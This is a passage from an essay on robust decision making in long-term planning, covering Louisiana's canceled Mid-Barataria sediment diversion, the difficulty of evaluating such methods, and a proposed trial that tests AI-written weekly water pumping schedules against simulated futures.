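The tool clearly shaped the list as a whole, but its influence on the best-known project, the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, is harder to establish. According to KATC's *Building Barriers* (2026), people had considered large diversions central to the state's coastal strategy for decades, so this one might well have been in the plan without the tool.

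Construction began south of New Orleans in 2023. The state canceled the project in July 2025 after spending more than $500 million. Governor Jeff Landry's administration objected to its cost, which had risen to about $3 billion, and to the harm that fresh water would do to oysters and shrimp. The project also faced a lawsuit from the local parish, and the US Army Corps of Engineers had suspended its permit.

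The analysis did consider harm to fisheries. The master plan's models estimated changes in oyster and shrimp habitat, and a later federal review predicted serious damage. The state's leaders at first accepted that damage in exchange for new land, but their successors did not. The analysis also included cost, but mainly as a single estimate for each project. The two scenarios varied the sea, the land and the weather but not construction prices, and they left out lawsuits, permits and elections.

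The master plan therefore tested whether the diversion would build land in a harsher climate, but not whether the state would finish it. Analysts could have added futures in which the cost doubled or a new governor stopped work halfway. These tests might have favored several smaller projects, each useful on its own. They might also have confirmed the original choice, since supporters of the diversion argue that nothing else would sustain as much land for as long.

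The cancellation does not show that the choice of project was wrong. The diversion never opened, so nobody will learn how much land it would have built. The state is still looking for ways to use the river. Baurick (2026), in *Louisiana’s accidental blueprint for restoring its coast*, reports that the state wants to deliberately repeat a way of creating land that the Army Corps discovered by accident in 2002.

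### Evaluations of the methods

Neither case shows whether robust decision making leads to better results than other ways of planning. That would require comparing similar agencies that did and did not use it, and researchers do not seem to have done this for long-term plans. Agencies that choose the method may have more money or more capable staff, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

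Existing evaluations measure things that are easier to observe. RAND researchers surveyed people who attended workshops at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water agency, and published the results in 2008. Such a survey can show whether participants found the analysis useful or changed their minds, but not whether the region later had a more reliable water supply. The fishery experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues compared people's choices under controlled conditions, but the problem they faced was imaginary.

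Other researchers compare methods with each other. In 2012, Hall and colleagues applied robust decision making and info-gap theory to the same climate policy problem and got similar, though not identical, recommendations. This agreement is mildly reassuring about both methods, but both analyses used the same model and could have shared its errors.

A backtest runs a method on old data and compares the result with what happened next. The closest examples come from short-term problems, and their results are mixed. Taylor and colleagues exposed dangerous reservoir rules by testing them on left-out years, while Mishra's robust rule for a bank's marketing did worse on later records than the bank's own practice.

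Researchers could backtest the whole method on the Colorado River by giving analysts only the data available in 1999, when the reservoirs were almost full, and asking them to test the operating rules of the time. But analysts today know that a long drought followed, and would probably include one in the futures they test. A language model trained on text written after 1999 has the same problem. Researchers could use a model trained only on older text, or disguise the river by changing its name and rescaling its flows, though a capable model might still recognize it.

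### A faster record for AI-written plans

Short plans avoid the problem of hindsight because their results arrive after the test. Suppose 50 water utilities each ask an AI system for a new pumping schedule every week. Before a schedule takes effect, analysts simulate it in several hundred futures with different weather, demand and pump breakdowns, and publish the conditions in which it fails. A week later, they check whether the real conditions were within the range they tested and whether any failures happened under the published conditions, such as very hot days with a pump out of service. A failure on a mild day with every pump working would suggest that the simulator is missing something.

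The utilities could also measure whether testing improves decisions. Reviewers would decide whether to use each new schedule or keep the previous one, and they would see the test results for only a random half of the schedules. If testing reduced the share of weeks with a shortage from 10 percent to 5 percent, a trial would need about 435 schedules in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fifty utilities would produce those 870 schedules in 18 weeks, though the trial should run longer because a heat wave can affect many utilities at once. The same trial with 30-year plans would need 870 cities and take 30 years.

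A good record on weekly schedules would justify some trust in the simulators, the reviewers and the AI system for that kind of work. It would be much weaker evidence about the city's 30-year plan. If 870 weekly schedules produced no shortages, the 95 percent upper limit on the weekly failure rate would be about 0.34 percent. A 30-year plan lasts 1,560 weeks, so at that rate it would have about five shortages, even if each week were like those in the trial.

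Many later weeks would differ from those in the trial. A week is too short for an aquifer to compact noticeably or for farmers to form a cartel. Operators can replace a bad schedule the following Monday, much sooner than they could replace a tunnel. A weekly schedule also does not have to survive a change of government, which the Mid-Barataria diversion failed to do.

The city can at least make its decision easier to judge later. When it approves the plan, it can publish the ensemble, the conditions under which the plan fails, the failures it has chosen to accept, and the plan it would otherwise have adopted. Ten years later, engineers can run both plans through the simulator with the rainfall and demand that occurred. The result for the rejected plan will depend on the simulator's accuracy, which they can check by comparing its result for the chosen plan with what happened.
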